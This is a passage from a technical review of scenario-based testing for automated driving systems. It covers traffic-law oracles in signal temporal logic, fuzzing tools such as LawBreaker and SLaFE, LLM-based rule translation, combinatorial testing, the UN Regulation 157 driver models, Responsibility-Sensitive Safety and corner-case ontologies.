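Writing a traffic rule formally often means adding details that the rule leaves out. Under Article 38, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. The article does not say how promptly they must clear the junction, so the team required the car to be moving within two time steps. If the car has not reached the line and the line is at most 3.5 units ahead, they required it to stop within three time steps. If those units are metres, a car at 30 km/h would need to brake at 9.9 m/s² to stop at the line, so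 the formula would report a violation that no driver could have avoided.

Users can and should change these numbers, because an ADS can fail such a test over a threshold that appears nowhere in the law. Sun and colleagues describe traffic laws as the gold standard for road safety until laws for automated vehicles exist, but in practice their oracle combines the law with their own reading of it.

### Scoring how close the ADS came to breaking a rule

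Inversion produces a situation but does not show which speeds and distances in it are dangerous. To search for them, engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. An interval may follow the operator, so F[0,2] means "at some point within the next two time steps".

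An STL formula gives a number as well as a yes or no. Take the rule "always keep at least d metres from the vehicle ahead". Its score, which the literature calls robustness, is

ρ = min over t of (distance(t) − d)

Suppose d is 10 m and the distance, measured once a second, is 25, 18, 12, 8 and 11 m. Subtracting d gives 15, 8, 2, −2 and 1, and ρ is the smallest of these, −2. The ADS broke the rule, and at the worst moment it was 2 m too close. If the smallest distance had been 14 m, ρ would have been +4, and at 10.5 m it would have been +0.5. The ADS would have followed the rule in both cases, but only narrowly in the second. An optimiser can therefore keep the +0.5 scenario, which came closer to a violation, change it slightly and try again.

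For "eventually", the score is the maximum over time instead of the minimum. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of the two scores. Taking the lower score can mislead a search when one score is a shortfall in metres and the other an excess in km/h, because the result depends on the units. The minimum over time also ignores duration, so a car that is 2 m too close for a moment gets the same score as one that is 2 m too close for a minute.

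### LawBreaker: searching for ways to break the law

Sun and colleagues used these scores to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS. They wrote each law from the driver's point of view, with variables such as "the traffic light ahead", so that one formula works on any map. Earlier approaches needed a new formula for each junction, containing the identifiers of its lights.

Their program derives the different ways to break each formula. If c must hold whenever a or b does, there are two: a without c, and b without c. A car can likewise break the yellow-light rule by hesitating on the stop line or by driving on when there was room to stop. The program writes each violation as its own formula and scores that, so the sign is reversed and a score of zero or more means that the violation happened. For "always drive below 80 km/h", the violation is "at some point, drive above 80", and a run with a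 top speed of 85 scores +5.

A genetic algorithm then generates scenarios. It runs 20 in the LGSVL simulator, keeps those closest to a violation not yet seen, and recombines and alters their speeds, positions, weather and vehicle types to make the next generation. After 20 generations it has run 420 scenarios. This kind of automated search with many altered inputs is called fuzzing.

The team could test only 24 of the 57 provisions it had written down, mainly because the simulator lacked the necessary roads and signals. The simulator had no railway tracks or arrow-shaped traffic lights, for example, and none of the twelve motorway provisions was testable. Apollo 5.0 or 6.0 broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated scenarios ended in an accident. Some violations, such as failing to move at a green light, involved no danger. The team gave Apollo the true positions of all objects instead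 of simulated sensor data, so none of these failures came from perception.

The guided search added little over random scenarios. Of 82 possible violations, it found 16 to 25 on average over four runs in each of three traffic situations, while random scenarios found 15 to 24. The largest gap was under five violations, for Apollo 6.0. The experiment is better evidence for the value of the oracle than for the search, since even random traffic exposed many violations once the team checked for them.

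Because the laws are separate from the scenarios, a designer can also take the situation from another source and use the law only as the oracle. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) does this with crash reports. It samples 100 of 2,538 cases from an American crash database, rebuilds them in simulation and checks an ADS based on Autoware, another open-source system, against California traffic rules.

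### Letting a language model read the rules

Engineers translated the rules by hand in all the work above except the crash-report study. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to translate rules from the Texas driver's handbook into descriptions, in a small formal language, of the weather, road, actors and behaviour required of the ego vehicle.

GPT-4 first drafts a description of the rule, using an example and a list of permitted terms. It is then prompted to compare the draft with the rule and correct any inconsistency. Finally, it replaces each term that is not on the list with the closest one that is, so "go straight" becomes "go forward". An ordinary program then searches the simulator's map for a stretch of road that fits the description and places the vehicles on it.

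To measure the errors, the authors wrote descriptions of 98 rules themselves and compared them with the model's:

| Version | Rules translated without error, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | about 30 |
| GPT-4, draft only | 71 |
| GPT-4, draft and self-check | 73 |
| GPT-4, draft, self-check and term list | 90 |

Asking the model to check its own work corrected only two more rules. Using the list of terms corrected 17. That step only swaps one term for another, so many of those errors were probably in the wording rather than in the model's understanding of the rule.

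Some of the remaining errors are more serious. GPT-4 sometimes confused what the ego vehicle is doing at the start with what the rule requires. A scenario could then begin with the ego vehicle already giving way, which leaves nothing to test. GPT-4 also missed facts that a rule only implies, such as that a road where cars change lanes must have more than one lane.

Deng and colleagues could run 54 of the 98 rules in the CARLA simulator after adding road signs and railway tracks to it. These rules gave 217 scenarios across eight maps, and the team ran them with four driving systems. Together, the systems broke rules 387 times, collided 198 times and failed to arrive in time 165 times.

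Students also watched videos of 75 scenarios and compared them with the rules. For 50 of them, no student thought the video mostly or totally failed to match. The clearest mismatches came from the simulator, where wet roads looked like shadows and the map data listed most broken lines as solid. The team later published TARGET in an IEEE journal.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, combine a language model with a search. Their system, SLaFE, uses GPT-4o-mini to list the road users and the violating action in a law. In a second stage, the model converts this list into five fields, including the ego vehicle's intention and the place where the violation would occur. The program builds starting scenarios from the fields and scores them with

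score = (area that the ego vehicle can reach and where it would break the law) / (total area that it can reach)

If the ego vehicle can reach 80 m² of road and 20 m² of that is an occupied pedestrian crossing, the score is 0.25. The search raises the score by placing other vehicles on the lawful part of the road and clearing the way to the crossing. It goes too far if the score reaches 1, because the ego vehicle then has nowhere lawful to go and a violation is not evidence of how well it drives.

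SLaFE also shares scenarios among similar laws, so a scene that nearly triggers one parking violation becomes a starting point for the others. The team tested Apollo 7.0 on ten rules, three Chinese and seven American, and gave each method three hours of computing time per rule:

| Method | Rules broken, out of 10 | Average time per rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| SLaFE | 10 | 5.1 minutes |
| VioHawk | 9 | 9.0 minutes |
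| ABLE | 3 | 22.5 minutes |
| LawBreaker | 2 | 29.0 minutes |
| AutoFuzz | 1 | 13.0 minutes |
| AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz | 0 | – |

VioHawk and ABLE are also designed to find breaches of traffic law, while the last three methods mostly look for collisions or simple violations. Sharing accounts for much of SLaFE's lead over VioHawk, because without it SLaFE found breaches of nine rules and took 8.6 minutes. Ten is a small number of rules, though, and seven of them concern crossings or parking, where one scene can easily test several laws. All the tests ran in LGSVL, a simulator whose developer announced the end of support in 2022.

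To check the model's work, Liu and colleagues had ten computer scientists rate the output of the first stage. The raters gave lower marks to the states of road users, because the model fills in what the law doesn't specify and sometimes invents an irrelevant vehicle or a wrong state. For the second stage, two researchers independently wrote the correct fields and settled their differences by discussion. The model got all ten rules right when asked separate questions for each field, seven with a single prompt, and only one with a single prompt that also asked for the intermediate list.

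People can review ten rules by hand, but a country's whole traffic code is much larger. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, decided which of 227 scenario labels, such as "T-intersection", apply to each of 310 Chinese provisions. The model found 96 per cent of the correct labels, but only 19 per cent of the labels it chose were correct. For instance, it attached "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that merely mention traffic lights. After the team trained a short additional input for each label, 76 per cent were correct. A designer who relied on the model without this training would build many tests around rules that do not apply.

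The large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the TARGET experiment suggests that today's models would make far fewer such errors. But when a law requires a suitable gap without defining it, a model can only propose a number, which someone then has to accept or reject.

### When rules conflict

Several rules can apply at once and leave a car no lawful way to move. Four of the Warwick group's example rules forbid crossing a solid line on the left, crossing one on the right, driving towards a pedestrian in the lane and reversing on a one-way road. Under these rules, a car in a one-way lane between two solid lines, with a pedestrian in front of it, can only wait. Bruto da Costa and colleagues call this a deadlock, which they define as a situation in which the rules forbid every available action. They suggest reasoning backwards from a deadlock to the scenes that cause it, but have not yet built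 a tool that could do so for a large set of rules.

When traffic rules conflict, human drivers usually break the less important one. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that came upon a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. An oracle that checks each rule separately would record a failure to stay in lane, even though the swerve avoided hitting the rider.

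ScenicRules therefore ranks rules by priority. It formalises 19 driving objectives from earlier work and sorts them into groups. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by staying on the correct part of the road, keeping a good distance from others, driving predictably and taking precautions. Progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can change the order, for example for an ambulance on duty.

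Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, "no collision" has three rules below it and weighs 8, the next weighs 4, and two rules tied at the bottom weigh 1 each. The error value of a run is the sum of the weights of the rules the ADS broke. Breaking all three lower rules gives an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, less than the 8 for a collision, so an ADS that breaks every other rule to avoid a collision still has a lower error value than one that collides.

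Chang and colleagues checked their order against a dataset in which people compared pairs of possible manoeuvres in 92 traffic situations. The order agreed with the majority preference in 80.9 per cent of pairs. A typical person agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such preferences, reached 82.3 per cent.

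The fixed order can conflict with people's preferences because the 19 rules do not consider who is responsible. In one situation, several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle. The default order favours swerving to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

Small changes in wording also matter. The rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the whole outline of the vehicle. Applying it only to the vehicle's centre changed the preferred manoeuvre in 69 pairs and changed which rule decided the comparison in 171 pairs.

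They then ran two simple driving programs through 227 scenarios. In most groups of scenarios, more than 90 per cent of runs broke at least one rule. With 19 rules, some about comfort or keeping to the middle of the lane, nearly every drive breaks at least one, so this percentage is a poor measure of safety. The error value separates the runs better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule-based program's error averaged 0.13 on ordinary scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists and 0.47 on near-accidents without them.

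### Obeying the law and driving safely

The conflicts above raise a more general objection, which is that a legal check measures the wrong thing. The TARGET results support it:

| ADS, from fewest to most collisions | Collisions | Rule violations | Failures to arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | 2 | 69 | 70 |
| Auto | 14 | 104 | 45 |
| MMFN | 70 | 119 | 23 |
| Autoware | 112 | 95 | 27 |

Auto broke more rules than Autoware but had an eighth as many collisions. One reason is that Auto, a program adapted from CARLA's simulated drivers, receives the true positions of other vehicles, while Autoware has to detect them and often missed stationary or slow ones. LAV had the best record on both rules and collisions, largely because it tends to slow down or stop at junctions even when they are empty. Ranked by legal violations alone, Autoware would come second, despite having the most collisions.

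LawBreaker's results are similar. Apollo 6.0 broke 14 laws, and for ten of them at least one of the runs that broke the law also ended in an accident. None of the runs that broke the other four, which include both rules on turn signals, ended in an accident. Sun and colleagues counted accidents that occurred in the same run as the violation, so these results do not prove that breaking the law caused the crash.

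The law can also be too lenient. A car that passes a row of parked vans at exactly the speed limit breaks no numerical rule. If a child steps out, the car may have breached only a general duty of care, a kind of provision that nobody has managed to formalise. Traffic law is also written for drivers who can see. It has no rule about a camera that misses a truck in glare, so a designer who works only from the law will not think of that test.

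These are good reasons not to use legal compliance as the only oracle, but a test that checks only for collisions misses violations that don't cause one. An ADS that runs a red light at an empty junction passes such a test, and will also run the light when the junction is busy. Violations were common when Jian and colleagues monitored 20 ADSs from research institutions at a Chinese competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Seventeen of the 20 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Experts confirmed every violation that the monitor reported.

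## How are the speeds, distances and combinations in a scenario chosen?

A traffic rule may lead a designer to put a pedestrian on a crossing, but it rarely specifies the weather or the pedestrian's distance from the ego vehicle, so the designer has to choose those values. Using just four values for each of the cut-in's five parameters gives 4⁵ = 1,024 concrete scenarios, and each additional parameter with four values quadruples the number.

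### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by assuming that most failures need only two or three particular values to occur together. If an ADS fails whenever it is night and the road is wet, any test with both values can expose the fault, whatever the other parameters are. The tester therefore needs a set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Such a set is a covering array. Here is one for three parameters with two values each:

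| Test | Light | Road | Vehicle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Car |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Truck |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Truck |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Car |

Four tests replace eight, and every pair (night and wet, wet and truck, and so on) occurs once. No test has a truck cutting in at night on a wet road, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

The count for the five-parameter cut-in works the same way. There are 10 ways to pick two of the five parameters and 16 pairs of values for each, which makes 160 pairs. One test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and an array with exactly 16 exists. For triples there are 10 × 64 = 640 combinations, again 10 per test, and 64 tests are enough. The reduction grows with the number of parameters. Twenty parameters with two values each have over a million combinations, but eight tests can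 cover every pair.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) writes such an array as CA(t, k, (v₁, …, vₖ)), for k parameters that have v₁, …, vₖ values respectively. The strength t is the size of the combinations that the array covers, so t is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. When t equals k, the array contains every possible combination. The tests can miss failures that need a combination of more than t values, so testers usually add other methods, such as random sampling. In the cut-in, the 16 pairwise tests contain a quarter of all triples.

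A covering array also needs a short list of values for each parameter, which suits weather types better than distances. If a designer uses gaps of 5, 20, 40 and 60 m to represent the range from 5 to 60 m, no test has a gap of 12 m. Sim-ATAV, the 2019 paper's tool, therefore uses covering arrays for discrete parameters and an automated search for continuous ones.

### Taking the values from an ontology

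A program can read the parameters and their values from an ontology, for example a road surface that is dry, wet or icy. Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020) compared two algorithms for doing this in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*. The result is an array of abstract tests, which another step turns into concrete ones for a simulator. They tried the method on an example from the automotive industry and concluded that it is usable in practice, which does not establish that it finds more failures than other methods.

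*ComOpT* (2021), an open-source tool that applies the same kind of testing to Baidu's Apollo, provides better evidence of failures. It found situations in which Apollo hit crossing pedestrians and others in which it could not complete a simple right turn. A search that looks only for near-collisions would be unlikely to find a car stuck at a corner. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) also lists studies that cover triples of values in lane changes and studies that use combinatorial testing to recheck an ADS after a software update.

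The array generator also needs the ontology's rules about impossible combinations before it starts. In the 16-test array every pair occurs exactly once, so if a tester deletes a test because it contains a forbidden pair, the nine other pairs in that test go untested.

In *BridgeGen*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote many such rules for a generator that works with the CARLA simulator. Heavy rain requires cloud, strong wind limits fog, and traffic lights appear only at junctions. CARLA's weather settings are independent of one another, so without these rules it can produce heavy rain from a clear sky.

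One of their rules also removes useful tests. It allows pedestrians to move only on crossings, so the generator never produces a person who steps out between parked vans. Bagschik and colleagues had pointed out this risk.

### Trivial, critical and unavoidable cut-ins

For speeds and distances, simple physics can show which values are worth testing. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the car ahead with a closing speed Δv, the car ahead keeps its speed, and the ego vehicle brakes at b after a reaction time τ. The gap shrinks by Δv × τ before braking starts and by Δv² / (2b) while the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

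gap = Δv × τ + Δv² / (2b).

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an attentive human driver, who reacts in roughly 0.75 s and brakes at roughly 6 m/s², needs 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 m. A fast ADS that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3 + 6.25 = 9.25 m. These values are illustrative, but they divide cut-ins at this closing speed into three groups.

An attentive driver avoids the collision if the gap is more than 15.8 m. A test at 40 m is trivial, and a pass shows only that the ADS detects cars and brakes at all. A collision at 20 m, the gap in the first section's example, is clear evidence of a fault.

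Between 9.25 and 15.8 m, the ADS has to do better than the attentive human driver to avoid a collision. A pass at 12 m is good evidence that it perceives quickly and brakes firmly. If it crashes, it has fallen short of what is technically possible, but the attentive driver would have crashed too.

At gaps below 9.25 m, even the fast ADS cannot avoid the collision by braking, so a pass-or-fail criterion is useless, but impact speed is still informative. At a gap of 8 m, the fast ADS hits the car at about 4.5 m/s, while one that never brakes hits it at 10 m/s. Steering, which the formula does not include, might still avoid the collision if the next lane is free.

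The limits rise steeply with closing speed:

| Closing speed | Gap a fast ADS needs | Gap an attentive driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 5.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 9.25 m | 15.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 18.6 m | 30.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 31.0 m | 48.3 m |

A gap of 20 m is therefore easy at 10 m/s and impossible at 20 m/s. If a designer picks the gap and the two speeds independently, many tests will be trivial or impossible. It makes more sense to choose the speeds first, then concentrate the gaps around the limits for the resulting closing speed.

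The required gap also depends on the road surface. Hao and colleagues give a thoroughly wet road a friction coefficient of 0.6, which limits braking to about 5.9 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the fast ADS needs 11.5 m to avoid a collision, compared with 9.25 m on a dry road. With a 10 m gap, it can avoid the collision only on the dry road, so the designer has to recalculate the gap when a covering array changes "dry" to "wet".

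### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also need to distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it as the first regulation for a system that takes over driving completely for part of a journey. The regulation requires that these systems not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

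The regulation uses two simulated human drivers to determine which collisions are preventable in three situations. These are a cut-in, a cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle), and sudden braking by the car ahead. A collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it by braking. Neither driver can steer to avoid a collision.

One of the two, "performance model 1", works with fixed thresholds:

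- It begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
- It needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
- It brakes only if time to collision is below 2 s.
- Its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s².

In the first section's cut-in, the car takes 4 s to change lanes and is 20 m ahead when it crosses the marking. If it moves sideways smoothly, it passes the 0.375 m threshold after about 0.8 s, when the gap is still 32 m. The model driver is ready to brake 1.15 s later, when the gap is about 20 m and the time to collision is 2 s. Braking to the other car's speed uses about 9.5 m of that gap, so the driver avoids the collision with about 10 m to spare. By the same calculation, the cut-in stays preventable down to a gap of about 9 m at the marking. This limit is lower than the 15.8 m above because the model driver starts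 to react before the car reaches the marking. A limit in metres is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also states when the gap is measured.

"Performance model 2", also known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, publishes the regulation with all the formulas. The model first checks whether the other car will enter the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed it:

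sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + length of both vehicles) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

If so, it calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score asks whether the gap would be enough if the other car braked hard, and the critical score whether it would be enough if that car kept its speed. For the critical score at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model compares the gap with two distances:

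- 10 × 0.75 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 20.0 m, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s²
- 10 × 0.75 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 15.8 m, with maximum braking of 6 m/s²

The critical score is 0 at 20 m or more, 1 below 15.8 m, and changes linearly in between. At 18 m it is 0.48, and the model brakes at 4 + 0.48 × (6 − 4) = 4.96 m/s². When the critical score is 0, the proactive score sets the braking between 0 and 4 m/s².

The sideways check makes this model react very early. In the example cut-in, with both cars 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, the check is met once the other car has drifted about 7 cm, which few drivers would notice. The proactive score is already 1 by then, because the model requires a gap of more than 100 m at 30 m/s. The model brakes at 4 m/s² before the other car reaches the lane marking.

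Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used reconstructions of 38 near-crashes after cut-ins, replacing each driver's braking with that of the models. The near-crashes came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. Model 1 generally reacted later than the drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. Model 2 braked much earlier than the drivers, and the researchers suggest it may be too sensitive to small sideways movements.

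The three crashes are a serious problem for the benchmark. Under model 1, if an ADS crashed in those situations, the collision would count as unpreventable, although an ordinary volunteer had prevented it. The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers. The events were near-crashes, so every driver in the sample had avoided a collision, and the sample left out distracted drivers and drivers who swerved. It also covers only cut-ins. But a model of a "competent and careful" driver should at least match the volunteers who managed to stop.

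*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the way a designer parameterises the three situations affects the result, by an amount that depends on the situation, the driver model and the pass criteria. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates an attentive driver many times to estimate the probability of a crash, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. This suits cases near the limit, where a small difference in reaction time determines whether the driver crashes.

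### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. As Ruan, Wang and colleagues summarise them in *ScenePilot* (2026), a vehicle must keep a safe distance in front and to the sides, not fight for the right of way, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid any collision it can without causing another. If every vehicle followed the rules, there should be no accidents.

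For one vehicle behind another, the safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. During the reaction time the rear vehicle accelerates at a, then brakes at only b_min, while the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at b_max.

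In the cut-in, the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s. With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 7 m/s², the RSS distance is d = 22.5 + 0.6 + 82.7 − 28.6 = 77.2 m. The earlier formula gave 15.8 m for the same reaction time and braking. Most of the difference arises because RSS allows for the front car making an emergency stop, whereas the earlier formula assumes that it keeps its speed.

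A car that cuts in 20 m ahead leaves the ego vehicle 57 m short of the RSS distance. Under RSS, the ego vehicle is not automatically at fault, because the other driver created the short gap, but it has to brake and restore the distance. If it does so properly and a collision still happens, the other driver is responsible. If the ego vehicle instead stays 20 m behind the car for the next minute, it is at fault.

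RSS therefore sets a different limit from the UN model drivers, which are used to judge whether a human could have stopped. If all the other vehicles in a test obey RSS and the ego vehicle still hits one, the ego vehicle is clearly at fault. If another vehicle breaks the rules, the tester has to check whether the ego vehicle responded correctly and whether the collision was avoidable. The result also depends on the chosen parameters. With b_min = 4 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises from 77 to about 119 m.

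### Searching within limits

Once designers can state which cases are possible and avoidable, they can let an optimiser look for the hardest of them. Ding and colleagues write this as

maximise g(F(x)) subject to K(x) ≥ 0,

where x is the scenario, F(x) is what the ADS does in it, g measures the risk, and K expresses the knowledge as a number that is negative when the scenario breaks a rule. For the cut-in, K could be the gap minus the gap that a fast ADS needs. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a 12 m gap gives K = 12 − 9.25 = 2.75, so the optimiser may use it. An 8 m gap gives −1.25, so it may not. Without this constraint, the optimiser would quickly learn to place the car directly in front of the ego vehicle.

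BridgeGen combines an ontology with several kinds of search. Hao and colleagues tested it on one crossroads in CARLA with one other vehicle, generating 1,000 scenarios with each method. They classified scenarios as critical using thresholds for collisions, the closest distance (under 2 m) and the ego vehicle's speed at that point.

| Method | Share of critical scenarios |
|---|---|
| Random values | 53.0% |
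| Particle swarm optimisation | 74.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 85.2% |

In a separate run with two objectives, random values reached 54.1 per cent and a genetic algorithm 64.9 per cent. Random sampling did well because the designers had already put the two vehicles on crossing paths. The paper gives a median closest distance of 12.19 m for the random scenarios in the table, which is inconsistent with 53 per cent of them coming within 2 m. The paper's constraints concern realism, such as requiring clouds when it rains, so the critical scenarios may include collisions that no driver could have avoided.

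ScenePilot, by Ruan and colleagues, addresses that problem by searching for scenarios that the ego vehicle could physically survive but does not. A reinforcement-learning program steers the other vehicle and receives two signals at every step. One estimates the risk of a collision from past runs, and the other, based on RSS, measures whether braking or steering could still prevent it. The program learns to increase the risk while a collision is still preventable by some margin, and to restore that margin when it shrinks too far.

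To find the physical limit, the team removed the reaction time from the RSS formulas and assumed maximum braking. For two vehicles in the same lane, they take the larger of two distances:

- the difference between their stopping distances, v_r² / (2a_r) − v_f² / (2a_f)
- the distance the rear vehicle gains before their speeds are equal, (v_r − v_f)² / (2(a_r − a_f))

The second distance is valid only if both vehicles are still moving when their speeds become equal. Suppose the rear vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s². Their speeds would become equal after 10 s, but the front vehicle stops after 2.9 s. The formula then gives 50 m, although 27.7 m is enough. With such values, ScenePilot would treat some avoidable collisions as unavoidable and tend to avoid useful tests.

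Across eight types of traffic situation, ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions in 89.3 per cent of runs. ChatScene, the best of seven other generators, reached 83.1 per cent, though its rate was higher than ScenePilot's in two of the eight types. Ruan and colleagues also found fewer physically impossible moments in ScenePilot's scenarios than in ChatScene's.

The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence about a production ADS, because the three driving programs in that experiment were very simple. Each received four numbers: its distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether a vehicle was in front. In a separate test with 100 left turns across traffic, the collision rate was 11 to 16 per cent for three more capable programs and 57 to 88 per cent for the simple ones. ScenePilot still caused more collisions than the older generator KING with each of the capable programs.

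The scenarios were also useful for training. One of the simple programs crashed in 85.4 per cent of test scenes before further training, 13.4 per cent after training on ChatScene's scenarios and 7.2 per cent after training on ScenePilot's. The test scenes used routes that the program had not trained on, but the same types of situation.

A search can still return the same crash many times with slightly different numbers. To address this, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish scenarios by two angles at the most dangerous moment: the difference between the vehicles' headings, and the direction of the other vehicle as seen from the ego vehicle. Their genetic algorithm keeps the most dangerous scenario in each region of these two angles, so it keeps a rear-end collision even if side-on collisions score higher.

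They compared the angle-based search with a version that keeps scenarios with different parameter values. Both used a population of 500 over 60 generations. In a representative run at an intersection, the parameter-based search returned six scenarios, all variants of two kinds of side-on encounter. The angle-based search returned four, which differed in angle or point of impact and included rear-end collisions. Its results were also more diverse on average over ten runs.

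Much of the duplication comes from the choice of parameters, which were the two vehicles' entry times and the other vehicle's speed. Both vehicles moved at constant speed, so if both enter two seconds later, the same encounter happens two seconds later. A search that compares parameter values counts these as different scenarios.

The ego vehicle in this experiment followed a fixed path at 5 m/s and never reacted, so the results are possible collisions rather than ADS failures. A tester could start from the four scenarios, but would have to run them with a real ADS that can respond and check which collisions it could have avoided. The tester would also have to decide what the other vehicle does when the ego vehicle brakes, and timing gets even harder with several road users.

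## How are rare objects and unexpected road conditions designed in?

A search over gaps and speeds can find the hardest version of a cut-in, but it can't produce a scenario with a vending machine in the lane, because none of its parameters represents one. Designers have to think of such objects themselves. They can work through a list of categories of rare situations, or start from a harm the vehicle might do and work back to the road conditions that could cause it.

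### Categories of corner cases

A corner case is a rare situation that the ADS has seldom or never met in its training or testing. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues sorted corner cases for cameras into levels, from errors in single pixels up to whole sequences of events. Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to lidar and radar and grouped them into three layers. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, reproduce this scheme, from which these examples come:

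| Layer | Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | A part of the sensor is faulty | A dead pixel in the camera |
| Sensor | Physical | The sensor works, but conditions spoil the measurement | A black car that the lidar does not register |
| Content | Domain | Everything looks different but means the same | Software from Europe drives in the United States |
| Content | Object | The network has never seen this kind of object | An animal on the road |
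| Content | Scene | Familiar objects appear in an odd place or number | People pictured on a billboard |
| Temporal | Scenario | The danger or oddity lies in a sequence of events | A person breaks a traffic rule |

The scenario level includes risky, anomalous and novel sequences. Risky sequences, such as a close cut-in, are familiar but can end in a collision. Anomalous sequences are unfamiliar and dangerous. Novel sequences, such as a cyclist weaving in the oncoming lane, are unfamiliar but harmless. They belong in a test programme because the right response is to drive on, so they show whether an ADS brakes unnecessarily for things it does not recognise.

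Several levels of the scheme depend on the training data. A kangaroo is an object-level corner case for a network trained in Germany but not for one trained in Australia, so a designer who does not know the training data can only guess which objects qualify. The scheme also concerns what sensors record, so it offers little help with scenes that look ordinary but require unusual behaviour, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

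### From a category to a running simulation

Bogdoll and colleagues wanted designers to be able to build scenarios at any of these levels from a single ontology. Their master ontology has 100 classes, 97 kinds of property, 67 ready-made individuals and 683 axioms. Its classes either name corner-case levels or come from the documentation of OpenSCENARIO XML (storyboard, event, trigger, weather). It therefore mainly describes how a scenario file is structured, and a person still has to come up with the idea for the scenario. The team took its ideas from the literature, dashcam videos and brainstorming sessions.

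In one of the scenarios, the ego vehicle suddenly drives into dense fog. Its details come from Guneshka's *Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving* (2022), the bachelor's thesis behind the paper:

1. The designer writes a short Python script that takes the default ego vehicle and weather from the master ontology and sets the vehicle's position and speed.
2. The script adds a trigger, which fires once the vehicle has travelled 70 m, and an action that changes the weather to dense fog.
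3. A generator program creates an individual for each of these items and links them. The resulting scenario ontology has 94 individuals, of which 67 are the defaults and 27 are new.
4. A converter works down from the storyboard to the single actions and writes an OpenSCENARIO file.
5. The CARLA simulator runs the file.

The designer doesn't need to know about ontologies. A program can merge two finished scenarios into one if both use the same street and no two objects start in the same place.

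The team built eight scenarios this way and merged some of them to make two more. Besides the fog, the scenarios include a vending machine toppling over near the car, three traffic signs falling onto the road, ten pedestrians running along the lane, a cyclist swerving in the oncoming lane, another car cutting in closely and a pedestrian running out. A separate script adds the dead pixels to the camera images afterwards.

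All ten scenarios ran as intended, but the team did not use them to test an ADS. The ego vehicle drove on autopilot, and its behaviour was outside the scope of the work. If this was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which gets its information from the simulator instead of a camera, neither fog nor dead pixels could have affected it. The fog scenario contains no other road users that the vehicle could fail to detect, and it is not part of either merged scenario.

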